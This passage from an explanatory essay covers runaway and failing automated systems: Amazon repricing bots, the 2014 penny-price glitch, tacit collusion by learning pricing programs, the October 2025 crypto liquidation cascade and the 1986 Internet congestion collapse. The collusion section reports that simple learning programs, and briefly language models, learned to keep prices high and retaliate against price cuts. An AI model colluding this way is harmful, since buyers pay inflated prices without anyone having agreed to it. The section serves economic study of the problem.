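The bots kept raising their prices despite the lack of customers. Sellers normally have a reason to cut the price of goods that don't sell, but both bots based their prices on competitors' prices, not on sales. None of the contemporary accounts mentions anyone buying the book at an inflated price. The harm was therefore slight: for some weeks, nobody could buy a new copy on Amazon at a normal price.

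On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody there had noticed the problem. Soon afterwards, bordeebook's price fell to $134.97, about 1.27 times profnath's, so its bot was evidently still using its old rule. One seller could stop the runaway prices alone because only two sellers were in the loop.

The price soon rose again, reaching $237.19 by 23 April, according to Anderson's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011). Three days later, according to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011), bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy, while a larger seller offered one in better condition for $197.67. By then, profnath was no longer competing. The $237.19 price doesn't match any step of the old sequence, so at least one of the sellers had probably changed its rule or set a price by hand.

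Predictable bots are also easy to exploit. Eisen and the people he talked to couldn't help looking for ways to profit from prices they could predict to five digits. Some sellers may already exploit such bots. A reader's comment on ChannelX (2014), a news site for online retailers, describes a seller who called a radio programme to explain his method. He said he lowered his prices so that competitors' bots would lower theirs, waited for those competitors to sell out at the low prices, and then raised his own again.

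### The penny sale of December 2014

Three and a half years after the book incident, a pricing error on Amazon drove prices down instead of up. Between about 7 and 8 p.m. on Friday, 12 December 2014, during the Christmas shopping season, thousands of products on Amazon's UK site were wrongly priced at as little as one penny. They belonged to independent retailers who used RepricerExpress, a repricing service based in Derry, Northern Ireland.

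The chief executive of the company behind RepricerExpress, as quoted by ChannelX, said only that a problem with the software had caused it to send incorrect prices to Amazon. This doesn't support the claim in Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) that the software generated a self-reinforcing loop. Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* points out that a safeguard meant to stop the software from going below the seller's minimum price somehow failed.

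If the bots had merely been undercutting each other, working minimum prices would have stopped the fall. Minimum prices did stop a fall in April 2018, during a fault at another service, Informed Repricer (2018). Its bots kept lowering the prices of products that already had the "Buy Box", Amazon's prominent purchase button, until they reached the sellers' minimums. After a code change, the software no longer detected that its own customer had won the Buy Box, so it may have treated the customer's price as a competitor's and undercut it. That would be a feedback loop involving only one bot.

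The 2014 incident was most likely caused by a fault in RepricerExpress rather than by interaction between programs. RepricerExpress would still have sent out the wrong prices if no other program on Amazon had reacted to it. The fault did so much damage because many retailers used the same supplier to set their prices. Business Insider's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p* (2014) reports an estimate of around 2,000 sellers and up to 75 million items, but the estimate came from Feedvisor, a competitor of RepricerExpress. ChannelX said it didn't know how many sellers were affected.

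### Losses and cancelled orders

Martin Le Corre, who sold toys and games, told The Guardian that he had received 1,600 orders by the end of the hour, some for 50 or 100 copies of the same product (*Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas as glitch cuts prices*). He learned about the problem when a competitor phoned to ask whether he knew that his whole range was on sale for a penny.

The largest sums in the news reports are for goods that customers ordered, most of which never left the warehouse. The director of the video games retailer Go2Games, for example, told City AM's *Small businesses make plea to Amazon customers over 1p glitch* that the fault had affected £358,000 of stock. According to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014), the company had shipped goods worth £10,990.78, about 3% of that stock, for which customers had paid £146.59. Other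 sellers did worse. Le Corre said that Amazon had already marked more than £30,000 of his orders as dispatched, and the owner of a fancy dress shop expected to lose between £15,000 and £20,000. These figures are the sellers' own, from the first few days, and several sellers feared bankruptcy.

Amazon said it had immediately cancelled the vast majority of the orders and would not charge sellers fees for them. For the remaining orders, it told sellers to ask their software supplier about compensation. EcommerceBytes asked RepricerExpress whether the sellers would have to bear these losses alone, and the chief executive replied that he didn't have all the answers yet (*Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*).

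A seller's losses depended largely on who shipped the orders. Retailers who shipped their own goods could see that an order was absurd and cancel it. Those who kept their stock in Amazon's warehouses had little chance to intervene, because Amazon packed and sent it for them. Stephen Palmer, who sold televisions and phones, told The Guardian that he asked Amazon to stop the penny orders. Twenty-four hours later, it marked an order for 59 mobile phones as dispatched. The warehouse system was built to ship paid orders quickly, without checking whether the price made sense.

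Cancelling orders also hurt sellers because Amazon scores them automatically, and cancellations and bad reviews lower the score. Stuart Cameron, a cosmetics seller, told City AM that his account's rating had fallen from excellent to poor within hours. RepricerExpress said Amazon had promised not to penalise anyone, but some customers whose orders had been cancelled left one-star reviews. One seller told EcommerceBytes that some retailers had already lost the Buy Box because of poor feedback. The wrong prices thus led to wrong quality scores, which other parts of Amazon's site then used.

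RepricerExpress stopped sending wrong prices within about an hour, but it still had to restore the prices it had already changed, and it was still doing so at 11:08 p.m. Cancellations and disputes continued through the weekend. A kill switch, a control that stops a running system at once, would have limited the number of wrong prices if somebody had used it early, but it could not have recovered items that had already shipped.

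### Amazon's limits on prices

According to EcommerceBytes, Amazon told UK sellers the week before the fault that from 14 January 2015 they could no longer opt out of all its checks for pricing errors at once. They would have to set a minimum and a maximum price for each product. Otherwise, Amazon would use default rules to detect potential errors and deactivate the affected listings. After the penny sale, the chief executive of RepricerExpress advised sellers not to switch off Amazon's pricing alerts. A similar fault at another repricing service had reportedly affected 100 merchants in 2012.

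One protection Amazon now uses is a fixed price range. Sellers who use Amazon's repricing tool set a minimum price and, optionally, a maximum. Amazon's developer guide *Manage automated pricing rules with SP-API* calls these limits "price guardrails". Amazon's *What is Automate Pricing?* says that if a seller sets no maximum, the tool keeps the price from going significantly above recent prices.

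Sellers who use outside software can set one price range in the software and another on Amazon. *Potential pricing errors*, a help page from the repricing company Repricer.com, explains that changing one doesn't change the other. If the software sends a price outside the range stored on Amazon, Amazon deactivates the listing. This is inconvenient when a seller forgets to update one of the ranges, but it means a fault in the software doesn't disable both safeguards. A minimum price stored on Amazon could have blocked many of the penny sales in 2014, even though RepricerExpress's own minimum wasn't working.

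The second protection is a check for prices that look wrong. Amazon tells sellers that it judges prices by several factors, including the price of the "Featured Offer", its current name for the offer in the Buy Box. It notifies the seller of a potential error, and in more serious cases it may deactivate the listing.

Amazon's explanations don't give exact thresholds. SellerEngine's *Amazon Price Alerts Explained* (2021), from a company that sells repricing software, reports a limit of six times the recent sales price or $200, whichever is higher. If this was correct and the last copy of the fly book had sold for $135, the limit would have been $810, and bordeebook would have hit it on the eighth day. But if the limit followed the previous day's asking prices, it would have risen along with the two bots' prices, which rose only 27% a day, and never stopped them. Any moving limit can have this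 weakness, including the price bands that stock exchanges use.

Price checks can also raise false alarms. In *Potential High Pricing Error*, a discussion started by Seller_kCQyfTeKnf6eX on Amazon's seller forum, somebody asks why Amazon deactivated a book priced at $10.95 when about six other sellers were charging more for the same title. Another bookseller replies that Amazon has disabled thousands of their listings and that they no longer try to fix them. People with complaints are more likely to post, so we can't use these messages to estimate how often the checks are wrong.

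Sellers who get many false alarms can loosen their price limits. SellerEngine advises that a minimum of $0.01 and a very high maximum can effectively prevent deactivations. Those limits give Amazon the price range it asks for, but they would permit both a penny sale and a $23.7 million book. Sellers lose money whenever a check wrongly blocks a listing, and serious faults are rare, so some may understandably choose limits that hardly restrict anything. A marketplace that relies on its sellers' limits also needs to check whether those limits are reasonable.

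Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* announces an Agent Policy with new requirements for sellers' use of AI and automation.

### Prices that settle too high

A penny mattress and a $23.7 million book are obvious mistakes, but pricing programs can also harm buyers by settling at a stable, plausible price that is higher than it would be under normal competition. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without an explicit agreement, for example because each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut.

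*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs could reach this result on their own. The programs used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and gradually learns how much profit each one brings, immediately and later. In the main version of the experiment, two programs sold similar products in a simulated market. Each period, both chose one of 15 prices at the same time. They could remember the previous period's prices, but they couldn't send each other messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

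Each product cost 1 to make. Two sellers who cared only about the current period's profit would charge about 1.47, while a cartel that maximised their joint profit would charge about 1.92. With typical settings, the programs' average profits were roughly 44% higher than under competition, which is about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. That 85% fell to 64% with three programs and 56% with four.

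High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. To rule this out, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period after both had finished learning. The other program cut its price in response, and over the next few periods both returned to roughly their old prices. The programs had learned to retaliate, which usually made a price cut unprofitable. This is also a feedback loop. The fly book's loop was harmful because it was unstable, but this one is stable. Its multiplier is below 1, so a departure from the high price shrinks with each turn, which keeps prices high.

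The main objection is that the programs learned too slowly to matter in a real market. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 periods, or about 24 years at one price change every 15 minutes. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then face competitors with different software in a market whose costs and customers keep changing. The experiment therefore shows that collusion can emerge without instructions, but not that it is common. The objection about speed is weaker for language models, which have reached high prices much faster in pricing experiments.

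Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect at German petrol stations, where advanced pricing software became widely available in 2017. German stations must report their price changes to a central database, so the researchers had detailed price records. They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in behaviour, such as a station changing prices more often or responding faster to competitors. If several such changes happened at about the same time, they counted the station as an adopter.

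Adopting the software didn't raise profit margins at stations without a local competitor. In areas with exactly two stations, margins rose only when both stations adopted it, by about 38%. (An earlier working paper estimated 28%.) This pattern suggests that competition between the stations had weakened. If the software had merely been better at predicting what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have benefited too.

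The study's obvious weakness is that the researchers inferred which stations used the software from changes in their pricing. A new manager or a new strategy might also change a station's pricing and raise its margin. Assad and colleagues tried to address this by using adoption across a station's brand, because a decision at headquarters shouldn't depend on conditions at one station. But headquarters may have introduced other changes at the same time. The results also don't show how the software raised margins. It may have learned to retaliate, like the programs in the simulation, or it may have matched competitors' price cuts so quickly that cutting prices no longer attracted customers.

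A safeguard that detects only sudden changes would miss this kind of harm. If a station sold petrol for €1.40 a litre at a margin of 8 cents, a gradual 38% rise in the margin would add about 3 cents, or 2%, to the price. German petrol prices often change by more than that within a day, so a threshold low enough to catch the increase would constantly raise false alarms.

Comparing a station's price with other prices doesn't reveal the harm either, because the competitor across the road is also expensive and, after a few months, so is every recent price on record. An authority has to estimate what the price would be if the stations competed normally, which requires information about costs and about similar places without the software. It also can't count on the sellers to report the problem. Unlike profnath, whose book nobody would buy at the listed price, a station owner whose customers keep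 paying the higher price has no reason to correct it.

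## The cryptocurrency liquidations of October 2025

On 10 October 2025, programs at cryptocurrency exchanges forcibly closed a reported $19 billion of customers' positions within about a day. The damage was obvious as it happened, unlike the slowly rising margins at German petrol stations, but nobody could stop trading everywhere at once. The exchanges compete and run their own software, but the same coins trade on many of them, so a large sale on one soon lowers the price on the rest.

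### How one forced sale leads to the next

Most of the positions were perpetual futures. Like the E-mini, a perpetual future follows the price of something else, in this case a coin, but it never expires. Regular payments between buyers and sellers keep its price close to the coin's.

These contracts are popular largely because they allow high leverage, which means a trader can hold a position many times larger than the money behind it. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 and buys futures on $10,000 worth of coins, which is 10 times leverage. The exchange holds the $1,000, called margin or collateral, to cover losses. The trader gains $100 if the coin rises by 1% and loses all the collateral if it falls by 10%.

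The exchange doesn't wait that long, because somebody else would have to bear any further loss. In Chitra's example, it closes the position once the price has fallen by 9%, when $100 of the collateral is left. Traders call this forced sale a liquidation, and the exchange's liquidation engine is the program that carries it out. If the price drops so fast that the engine can only sell at 12% below the starting price, the loss is $1,200 and the exchange is $200 short.

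A forced sale can also trigger the next one. Suppose Ana bought when the coin cost $100 and Ben bought at $99, both with 10 times leverage. The engine will sell Ana's position if the price falls to $91.00, and Ben's if it falls to $90.09. If bad news lowers the price to $91, the engine sells Ana's position. In a thin order book, this sale might push the price down to $90, which would trigger the sale of Ben's position without any further news.

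With thousands of positions, the loop multiplier is the amount of further forced selling that each dollar of forced selling triggers by lowering the price. If $10 million of forced sales lowers the price by 0.1%, and each 0.1% fall triggers another $4 million, the multiplier is 0.4 and the selling fades after a total of about $17 million. If market makers then withdraw and the same $10 million lowers the price by 0.3%, it triggers $12 million. The multiplier is now 1.2, and the selling grows until the price has fallen past most of the levels that trigger forced sales.

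Exchanges keep insurance funds for shortfalls like the missing $200. When a fund runs out, many exchanges use auto-deleveraging, which closes some profitable positions to cover the losses on bankrupt ones. There are profitable positions to close because every future has a seller who gains when the price falls. Most exchanges choose whose positions to close by ranking traders by profit times leverage, a formula that the exchange BitMEX introduced in 2016.

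### The evening of 10 October

All times in this section are UTC, four hours ahead of New York.

Bitcoin had reached a record of about $126,000 a few days earlier. According to CoinGlass' *2025 Crypto Derivatives Market Annual Report*, the total value of open positions in crypto derivatives peaked at $235.9 billion on 7 October. *Derivatives-Driven Unwind* (2025) recounts that prices first weakened at about 17:00 on the 10th, when President Trump threatened new tariffs on Chinese goods. At 20:50 he announced a 100% tariff. White notes in *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown* that traditional markets were closed by then. Crypto exchanges trade around the clock, so they were among the few places where investors could react immediately.

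The clearest record comes from Hyperliquid, an exchange that logs every forced sale on a public blockchain. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, found that 88% of the forced selling that reached Hyperliquid's order book after 20:50 did so within thirty minutes. The worst minute was 21:19, when the exchange liquidated positions worth $641 million. According to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026), Hyperliquid also used auto-deleveraging to close winning positions in three waves between 21:16 and 21:21. The first wave mainly affected smaller coins, and the third and largest reached Bitcoin and Ether. Over the whole day, Hyperliquid closed about $2.05 billion of positions this way.

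Market makers' programs withdrew automatically, according to MEXC's summary of a review by Binance, the largest exchange. Such programs had withdrawn from individual shares in much the same way in 2010. Garcia Seuma found that the price effect of a trade on Hyperliquid, as implied by that exchange's quotes, averaged 3.2 to 9.1 times its normal level across six major coins.

Bitcoin fell from $122,574 to $104,783, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. That 14.5% drop was enough to liquidate somebody who had bought at the day's high with 10 times leverage, but not with 5 times. Smaller coins fell much further. CoinDesk's *The $19 Billion Liquidation That Shook Crypto* (2025) puts the average fall at about 47%, which would wipe out a buyer with only 3 times leverage.

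How far a coin's price fell depended on the exchange. A coin called ATOM fell from $4 to $0.001 on Binance, but by only 20–30% on Coinbase. Binance said that limit orders several years old contributed to such falls, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025). These orders would have had the same effect as the one-cent placeholder quotes for Accenture shares in 2010.

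### What the $19 billion counts

The $19 billion figure comes from CoinGlass, a data company, which also counted more than 1.6 million liquidated traders. The figure measures the size of the positions, not the money their owners lost. If every trader had used 10 times leverage, $19 billion of positions would have required $1.9 billion of collateral.

The count is probably too low. Binance's documentation, *Liquidation Order Streams*, states that its public data feed includes only the latest liquidation per contract in each second, so a hundred forced sales of the same Bitcoin futures contract within one second show up as one. The Block's *Hyperliquid founder criticizes CEXs for underreporting liquidation data after market wipeout* reports his claim that the feed could understate liquidations a hundredfold under some conditions, but he runs a competing exchange. CoinGlass itself thinks the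 true total was $30–40 billion.

Other counts are lower. The exchange Bybit (2025) and the research firm Block Scholes reported $6 billion. CoinGecko reports $6.93 billion within forty minutes and describes this as 70% of the total, which implies a total of just under $10 billion. According to CoinGlass, the value of all open positions fell by more than $70 billion in one day. This is only a very rough ceiling on liquidations, because it includes positions that traders closed voluntarily and the effect of lower prices on those that stayed open.

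Even by CoinGlass's count, liquidations that day were about twice the previous record, not ten times as some accounts suggest. CoinMarketCap's *Crypto Liquidations Dashboard* lists $19.16 billion for 10 October 2025 and $9.94 billion for 18 April 2021.

### A dollar token worth 65 cents on one exchange

Traders on Binance could use several kinds of token as collateral, including USDe, which its issuer Ethena designed to stay close to one US dollar. Bloomberg's *Third-Largest Stablecoin Briefly Loses Dollar Peg in Crypto Rout* (2025) reported that USDe fell to 65 cents on Binance during the crash. But according to The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy*, it stayed around $1 in trading pools on the blockchain, and Ethena's founder said the company had redeemed $2 billion of it within 24 hours without problems.

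This local price mattered because Binance used its own market prices to value collateral. Suppose a trader holds $10,000 of USDe as collateral for $100,000 of Bitcoin futures. If Bitcoin falls 6%, the trader loses $6,000 and has $4,000 of collateral left, above the $1,000 at which the engine would sell. But if Binance values USDe at 65 cents, the collateral counts as $6,500. That leaves $500 after the loss, so the engine sells. Any USDe that the exchange then sells on its own market lowers the price there again, which puts more accounts at risk.

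Binance had apparently recognised the weakness. According to Hauzen's *Binance's Role In The 10 October 2025 Crypto Crash* (2026), a law firm's note, the exchange had announced on 6 October that a new valuation method would take effect on the 14th. The note also repeats an unproven claim that attackers used the gap to sell $90 million of USDe and profit from the resulting liquidations. Whoever sold the tokens, the flaw was in one exchange's valuation method, and Binance could have found it alone by simulating a fall in USDe on its own market while the price elsewhere stayed at $1.

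Arbitrage traders would normally have closed the gap by buying USDe on Binance and selling it elsewhere, but on 10 October it was difficult to move tokens and money between venues. According to CryptoNewz's (2026) report on Binance's review, transfers within Binance slowed between 21:18 and 21:51. Fees on Ethereum, a blockchain that carries many of these transfers, rose sharply. The investor Haseeb Qureshi, quoted in The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?*, said that Binance's connections for trading programs were so unstable that market makers couldn't move their holdings. Menkveld and Yueshen blamed a similar breakdown of arbitrage for part of the damage in 2010.

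### How auto-deleveraging breaks hedges

Auto-deleveraging assumes that a trader can afford to lose a profitable position, but market makers often can't, because they use gains on one exchange to offset losses on another.

Suppose a firm owns $1 million of a coin on exchange A and has sold $1 million of futures on the same coin on exchange B. If the price falls by 40%, the firm loses $400,000 on A and gains $400,000 on B. But if exchange B closes the futures position after the first 10%, the firm gains only $100,000 on B and would still lose $400,000 on A if it held its coins. It will probably sell them before the loss gets that large, which lowers the price further, and it has good reason to stop buying from anyone else.

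CoinGlass reports that this happened to large market makers, including Wintermute, when exchanges closed their futures positions at prices far from the market. BitMEX calls the event a "microstructure failure" in a report covered by Jaupi in *Crypto Derivatives Market Reset After Oct. 10 Crash*. According to BitMEX's release in AAP's *BitMEX Report Finds Crypto Perpetuals Enter Post-Yield Era*, auto-deleveraging damaged hedged positions, market makers responded by offering less liquidity, and order books became the thinnest since 2022. BitMEX competes with the exchanges it criticises, which use the ranking formula it introduced.

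Within a single exchange, closing positions outside the order book can instead calm the market. In Hyperliquid's worst minute, its backstop, which takes over positions that the order book can't absorb, handled $576 million of the $641 million in forced sales, and only $64 million reached the order book. Without the backstop, the order book would have faced ten times as much selling in that minute, which would probably have pushed prices down much further. A designer who looked only at Hyperliquid could therefore conclude that the mechanism worked, even while a market maker whose hedge it had just removed was selling coins elsewhere.

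Hyperliquid also seems to have closed more winning positions than necessary. Chitra compared its choices with simpler rules that would have covered the same shortfall and estimated that profitable traders lost an extra $45.0–51.7 million. Chitra proves that no auto-deleveraging rule can fully protect the exchange's solvency, its future revenue and fairness to traders at the same time, but the size of the loss can still vary considerably with the rule.

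### No halt across exchanges

The five-second pause in 2010 had to halt trading in only one order book, but Bitcoin futures trade on dozens of exchanges. CoinGlass notes that crypto has no clear equivalent of the circuit breakers and restart auctions used in stock and futures markets.

Binance could have paused trading on its own exchange, but it handled only about 29% of derivatives trading on centralised exchanges in 2025. Even a joint pause by the four largest exchanges would have covered about 62% of that trading. Traders who wanted to sell would have gone to the remaining exchanges, as sellers did in 2010 when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading.

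Leverage makes a pause on one exchange even riskier. If the price falls by 12% elsewhere during the pause, every long position opened near the old price with 10 times leverage has lost more than its collateral by the time trading resumes. The exchange would have been better off selling earlier. Each exchange therefore has a reason to keep its liquidation engine running, even if all of them would benefit from stopping together.

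The main obstacle is the lack of a common authority. Even Hyperliquid, which runs on a blockchain, leaves some operations to a fairly small group, and Chitra mentions emergency measures there after earlier incidents. But no regulator has power over all the exchanges, which operate under very different national rules, and the exchanges had not agreed on when to stop or who would decide.

### Compensation and new rules

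Binance paid about $283 million within two days to customers who had used USDe or two similarly affected tokens. Its compensation later reached $328 million, and it added a $300 million support programme, which is consistent with the total of around $600 million in Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026). According to Hauzen, Binance refused to cover losses from "market fluctuations or unrealized profits", so those customers would have to bring their own claims.

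Binance also changed how it values the affected tokens. It now considers what the issuer will pay for them and applies a soft minimum price to USDe, so a shortage of buyers on the exchange should do less damage. But if USDe loses its value for good reason, Binance may be slow to recognise that its customers' collateral is worth less.

Bloomberg's *Binance Tightens Market Making Rules In Wake of Crash Criticism* (2026) reported that Binance banned revenue-sharing between market makers and token issuers in March 2026. The ban addresses conflicts of interest rather than the withdrawal of liquidity during a crash. Hyperliquid lost customers, and some commentators blamed its auto-deleveraging. Chitra found that the value of open positions on Hyperliquid was still down by nearly half at the end of November 2025, while the value on Binance had recovered.

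### Was it mostly an outside shock?

Binance attributes the crash to the tariff news, high leverage and vanishing liquidity. It says that about 75% of liquidations happened before the errors in its token prices, which lasted from 21:36 to 22:15. The errors began 17 minutes after the worst minute on Hyperliquid, so the fall of USDe can't have started the crash, although it may have prolonged it.

Garcia Seuma's measurements support a broader version of this view. On Hyperliquid, the loop multiplier was about 0.03 the day before the crash and peaked at about 0.2 in the half hour after the announcement. In that half hour, each $100 million of forced sales lowered the price by about 0.33%, which triggered roughly another $20 million. At that rate, feedback adds only about a quarter to the original selling. Most of the forced sales would have come directly from the first fall in price, which reached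 the triggers of thousands of positions at once. This would make the crash mainly a case of harm from a common signal.

A second calculation gives a multiplier of about 0.12. It compares the $644 million of forced sales in the first thirty minutes with the total of $733 million over 15.7 hours, which includes those thirty minutes. But it counts all forced sales in the first thirty minutes as part of the original shock. Liquidation engines can react within seconds, so a chain reaction could have started and finished in that time without raising the calculated multiplier. The estimate of 0.2 doesn't depend on this assumption, but it is an average over half an hour in which conditions changed greatly, so the multiplier could have briefly exceeded 1.

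Both estimates cover only Hyperliquid. If it held a fifth of the positions at risk, the same fall in price would have forced about five times as much selling across the whole market, and the multiplier would have been close to 1. But if other exchanges were selling at the same time, their sales caused part of the fall attributed to Hyperliquid's. The two errors could roughly cancel out. Garcia Seuma leaves feedback between exchanges to future work.

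A market that is slowly becoming unstable should take longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. In *Where does the criticality live?*, Garcia Seuma (2026) looked for this pattern before seven crypto crashes and found it in the price before five. The exceptions were the crashes of October 2025 and February 2025, which both followed sudden tariff news. The missing pattern is consistent with an outside shock, but it doesn't rule out a strong feedback loop, because the multiplier can rise within minutes when market makers leave.

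The quick recovery, however, suggests that the tariff news alone did not justify the lower price. By early Monday, Bitcoin was back at $115,353, having regained about 60% of the distance between Friday's low and high. The rebound could instead reflect a change in traders' expectations about tariffs over the weekend. ATOM is stronger evidence that the news was not the only cause, because the news can't explain why the token fell by 99% on Binance and by 20–30% on Coinbase.

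To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need time-stamped records of every liquidation on all the large exchanges, including the price and collateral value that triggered it. They could then estimate which positions the first fall in prices would have liquidated by itself and which were liquidated only after other forced sales. They could also test Garcia Seuma's prediction that the multiplier is higher on exchanges without a backstop like Hyperliquid's. Binance's records would be the most useful, but it has stopped publishing its files of individual liquidations.

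## The Internet congestion collapse of 1986

In October 1986, the connection between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits a second to 40. A page of 2,000 characters that used to take half a second to send now took nearly seven minutes. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) describes this as the first of a series of "congestion collapses". As with the cryptocurrency exchanges of 2025, many organisations owned the computers involved and nobody could stop them all at once. But engineers fixed this problem, mainly by changing a few lines of the program that each computer used to send data.

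### Packets, queues and timers

A computer that sends a file over the Internet splits it into packets, small blocks of data that travel separately. Routers, the machines that connect networks, pass each packet towards its destination. When packets arrive faster than the outgoing line can carry them, the router holds them in a queue, and it discards packets when the queue is full.

Because packets can disappear, the receiver sends back a short acknowledgement of the data that has arrived. The sender starts a retransmission timer when it sends data, and sends the data again if the timer runs out before the acknowledgement comes. These rules are part of the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which runs on the sending and receiving computers rather than on the routers. TCP also limits how many unacknowledged packets a sender can have in transit, a limit called the window.

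A timer can run out because a packet is lost or because it is still waiting in a long queue. In the second case, the resent copy is useless and makes the queue longer. Suppose the timer is set to two seconds, but a queue raises the round-trip time (from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement) to five seconds. A sender that resends every two seconds will send three copies of each packet. If all senders do this, two thirds of the network's capacity goes to duplicates, which lengthens the queues and causes more timers to run out.

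Jacobson describes the loop with a simple equation:

Lᵢ = N + γLᵢ₋₁

Here Lᵢ is the load on the network during one interval of about a round trip, and N is the new traffic. The loop multiplier, γ, is the fraction of the previous interval's load that comes back because it is still in the queue or because the delay made senders resend it. If N is 100 packets and γ is 0.5, the load settles at 200 packets. If γ is 1.1, the load grows by more than 10% every interval.

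### Nagle's warning

John Nagle had described this loop almost three years before the 1986 collapse. *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks* (Nagle, 1984) reported on a private network that connected four Ford sites in the United States and England over heavily loaded lines. Nagle and his colleagues pushed the network into collapse to see what would happen. The load stopped growing once the routers' memory was full and they had to discard packets, but the network didn't recover. It stayed in a condition Nagle called "stable", carrying several copies of every packet, with throughput at a small fraction of normal.

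Adding memory to the routers would have made the congestion worse. A longer queue lets the round-trip time rise further before a router discards any packets, so senders have more time to add duplicates.

The ARPANET, the US Defense Department's network, rarely had this problem because it had plenty of spare capacity, so its good record was weak evidence that TCP would work on a full network. Nagle warned that the ARPANET's recent split into two networks and the growth of other networks connected to it had made better congestion control necessary.

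Nagle also reports an incident in late 1983 that had a simpler cause. A bug in one ARPANET computer made it resend the same packet as fast as the network would accept it. Ford's router repeatedly signaled the computer to slow down, but it ignored the signals. The flood of packets effectively cut Ford's network off from the ARPANET for several hours, until the faulty computer crashed.

### How independent the programs were

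The programs that collapsed the network in 1986 had different owners but were not fully independent. Sun workstations, for example, used the TCP program from Berkeley Unix, an operating system developed at the university. Jacobson and his colleague Mike Karels investigated this program and found that it was misbehaving.

Separately written programs often had similar weaknesses. Nagle found the same problems in many versions of TCP, and the TCP specification suggested a timer formula that failed under heavy load. Jacobson and Karels (1988), in a revised *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, blame much of the congestion on how programmers had implemented the protocols, and warn that the "obvious" implementations can produce exactly the wrong behaviour. The collapse therefore combined a feedback loop with the harm caused by many programs sharing the same flaws. Having more programmers write their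 own versions might not have helped, since many would have made the same obvious choice.

The shared code probably made the problem easier to fix. Jacobson and Karels put their changes into Berkeley's TCP, so the computers that used it could get them through an ordinary software update.

### New rules for senders

Jacobson starts from the principle that once a connection is running at full speed, a sender should add a new packet only when an old one has left the network. He calls this "conservation of packets". Acknowledgements let a sender do this without knowing the state of the whole network. They arrive as fast as the slowest line on the path delivers packets, so a sender that waits for them sends at that rate. The new rules bring a connection to this state and keep it there.

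A new connection has no acknowledgements to pace its sending. Older programs sent a full window at once, and a router between a fast local network and the ARPANET could receive eight packets at 200 times the speed of the outgoing line. With an algorithm called slow start, the sender begins with a window of one packet and increases it by one for every acknowledgement. Despite the algorithm's name, the window doubles every round trip, from one packet to two, then four, then eight.

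The TCP specification suggested waiting about twice the average round-trip time before resending a packet. Jacobson calculates that this works only while the network is at most 30% full. At 75%, round-trip times can vary by a factor of sixteen, so many timers run out when the packet is only delayed. Under the new rule, the sender waits for the average plus twice the typical deviation from it. With an average of 1 second, the sender waits 1.2 seconds if the typical deviation is 0.1 seconds, and 3 seconds if it is 1 second. After each failed resend, the sender waits longer before trying again, typically twice as long.

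**Additive increase and multiplicative decrease.** With good timers, a timeout usually means that a router with a full queue has discarded a packet. The sender then halves its target for the window. While no packets are lost, it increases the window by only about one packet per round trip to test for spare capacity. Jacobson rejects increasing the window by a percentage because that would soon overload the network again, and queues take much longer to clear than to build.

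Suppose that the path has room for 15 packets, including those in queues, and that a single sender uses it. Its window develops as follows, with one number per round trip:

1, 2, 4, 8, 16 (loss)

1, 2, 4, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 (loss)

After the first loss, the sender records half its window, 8 packets, as a threshold and goes back to one packet. It doubles the window until it reaches the threshold, then adds one packet per round trip. The second line repeats while conditions stay the same. If other traffic leaves room for only 7 packets, the sender soon settles into a shorter cycle: 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 (loss). Later versions of TCP can often detect a loss from repeated acknowledgements before the timer runs out, and then they halve the window instead of going back to one packet.

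### Why the rules work without a coordinator

After the change, senders responded to congestion by reducing their traffic instead of adding to it. Jacobson's condition for stability is that senders reduce their traffic at least as quickly as the queues grow. A sender doesn't need to know how many others there are or what programs they use, because they all affect the same queue and it can tell from a lost packet that the queue is full.

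The rules also tend to even out the senders' shares. Suppose two senders share a path that overflows at 24 packets, and their windows are 20 and 4. If both lose a packet and halve their windows, they have 10 and 2. Both then add one packet per round trip until the path overflows again at 16 and 8. The next two overflows come at 14 and 10, then at 13 and 11. Each halving also halves the gap between them, while adding equal amounts leaves the gap unchanged. (This ignores the restart from one packet and assumes that both lose packets at the same time.)

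Jacobson tested the window rule with four computers at the laboratory, each sending one megabyte to a different computer at the university over the same line. Without the rule, about 4,000 of the 11,000 packets were repeats, which wasted a quarter of the line's capacity, and one of the four transfers got only 2% of the capacity. With the rule, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats and the transfers used the whole line. Two transfers still ran almost twice as fast as the others, because the slower two were sending to computers whose older software delayed acknowledgements. Jacobson chose conditions that would cause congestion, but he notes that ordinary use could easily cause it too.

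Computers could adopt the new rules one at a time because the rules required no changes to routers, which already discarded packets when their queues were full. A rival proposal needed a new marker in every packet and changes to all existing routers. Slow start could also improve a computer's own transfers immediately. In another of Jacobson's tests, a single transfer without it used only 35% of the available capacity and sent some of its data five times. With slow start, the same transfer wasted no capacity on resending data and reached full speed after about two seconds.

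### Senders that do not slow down

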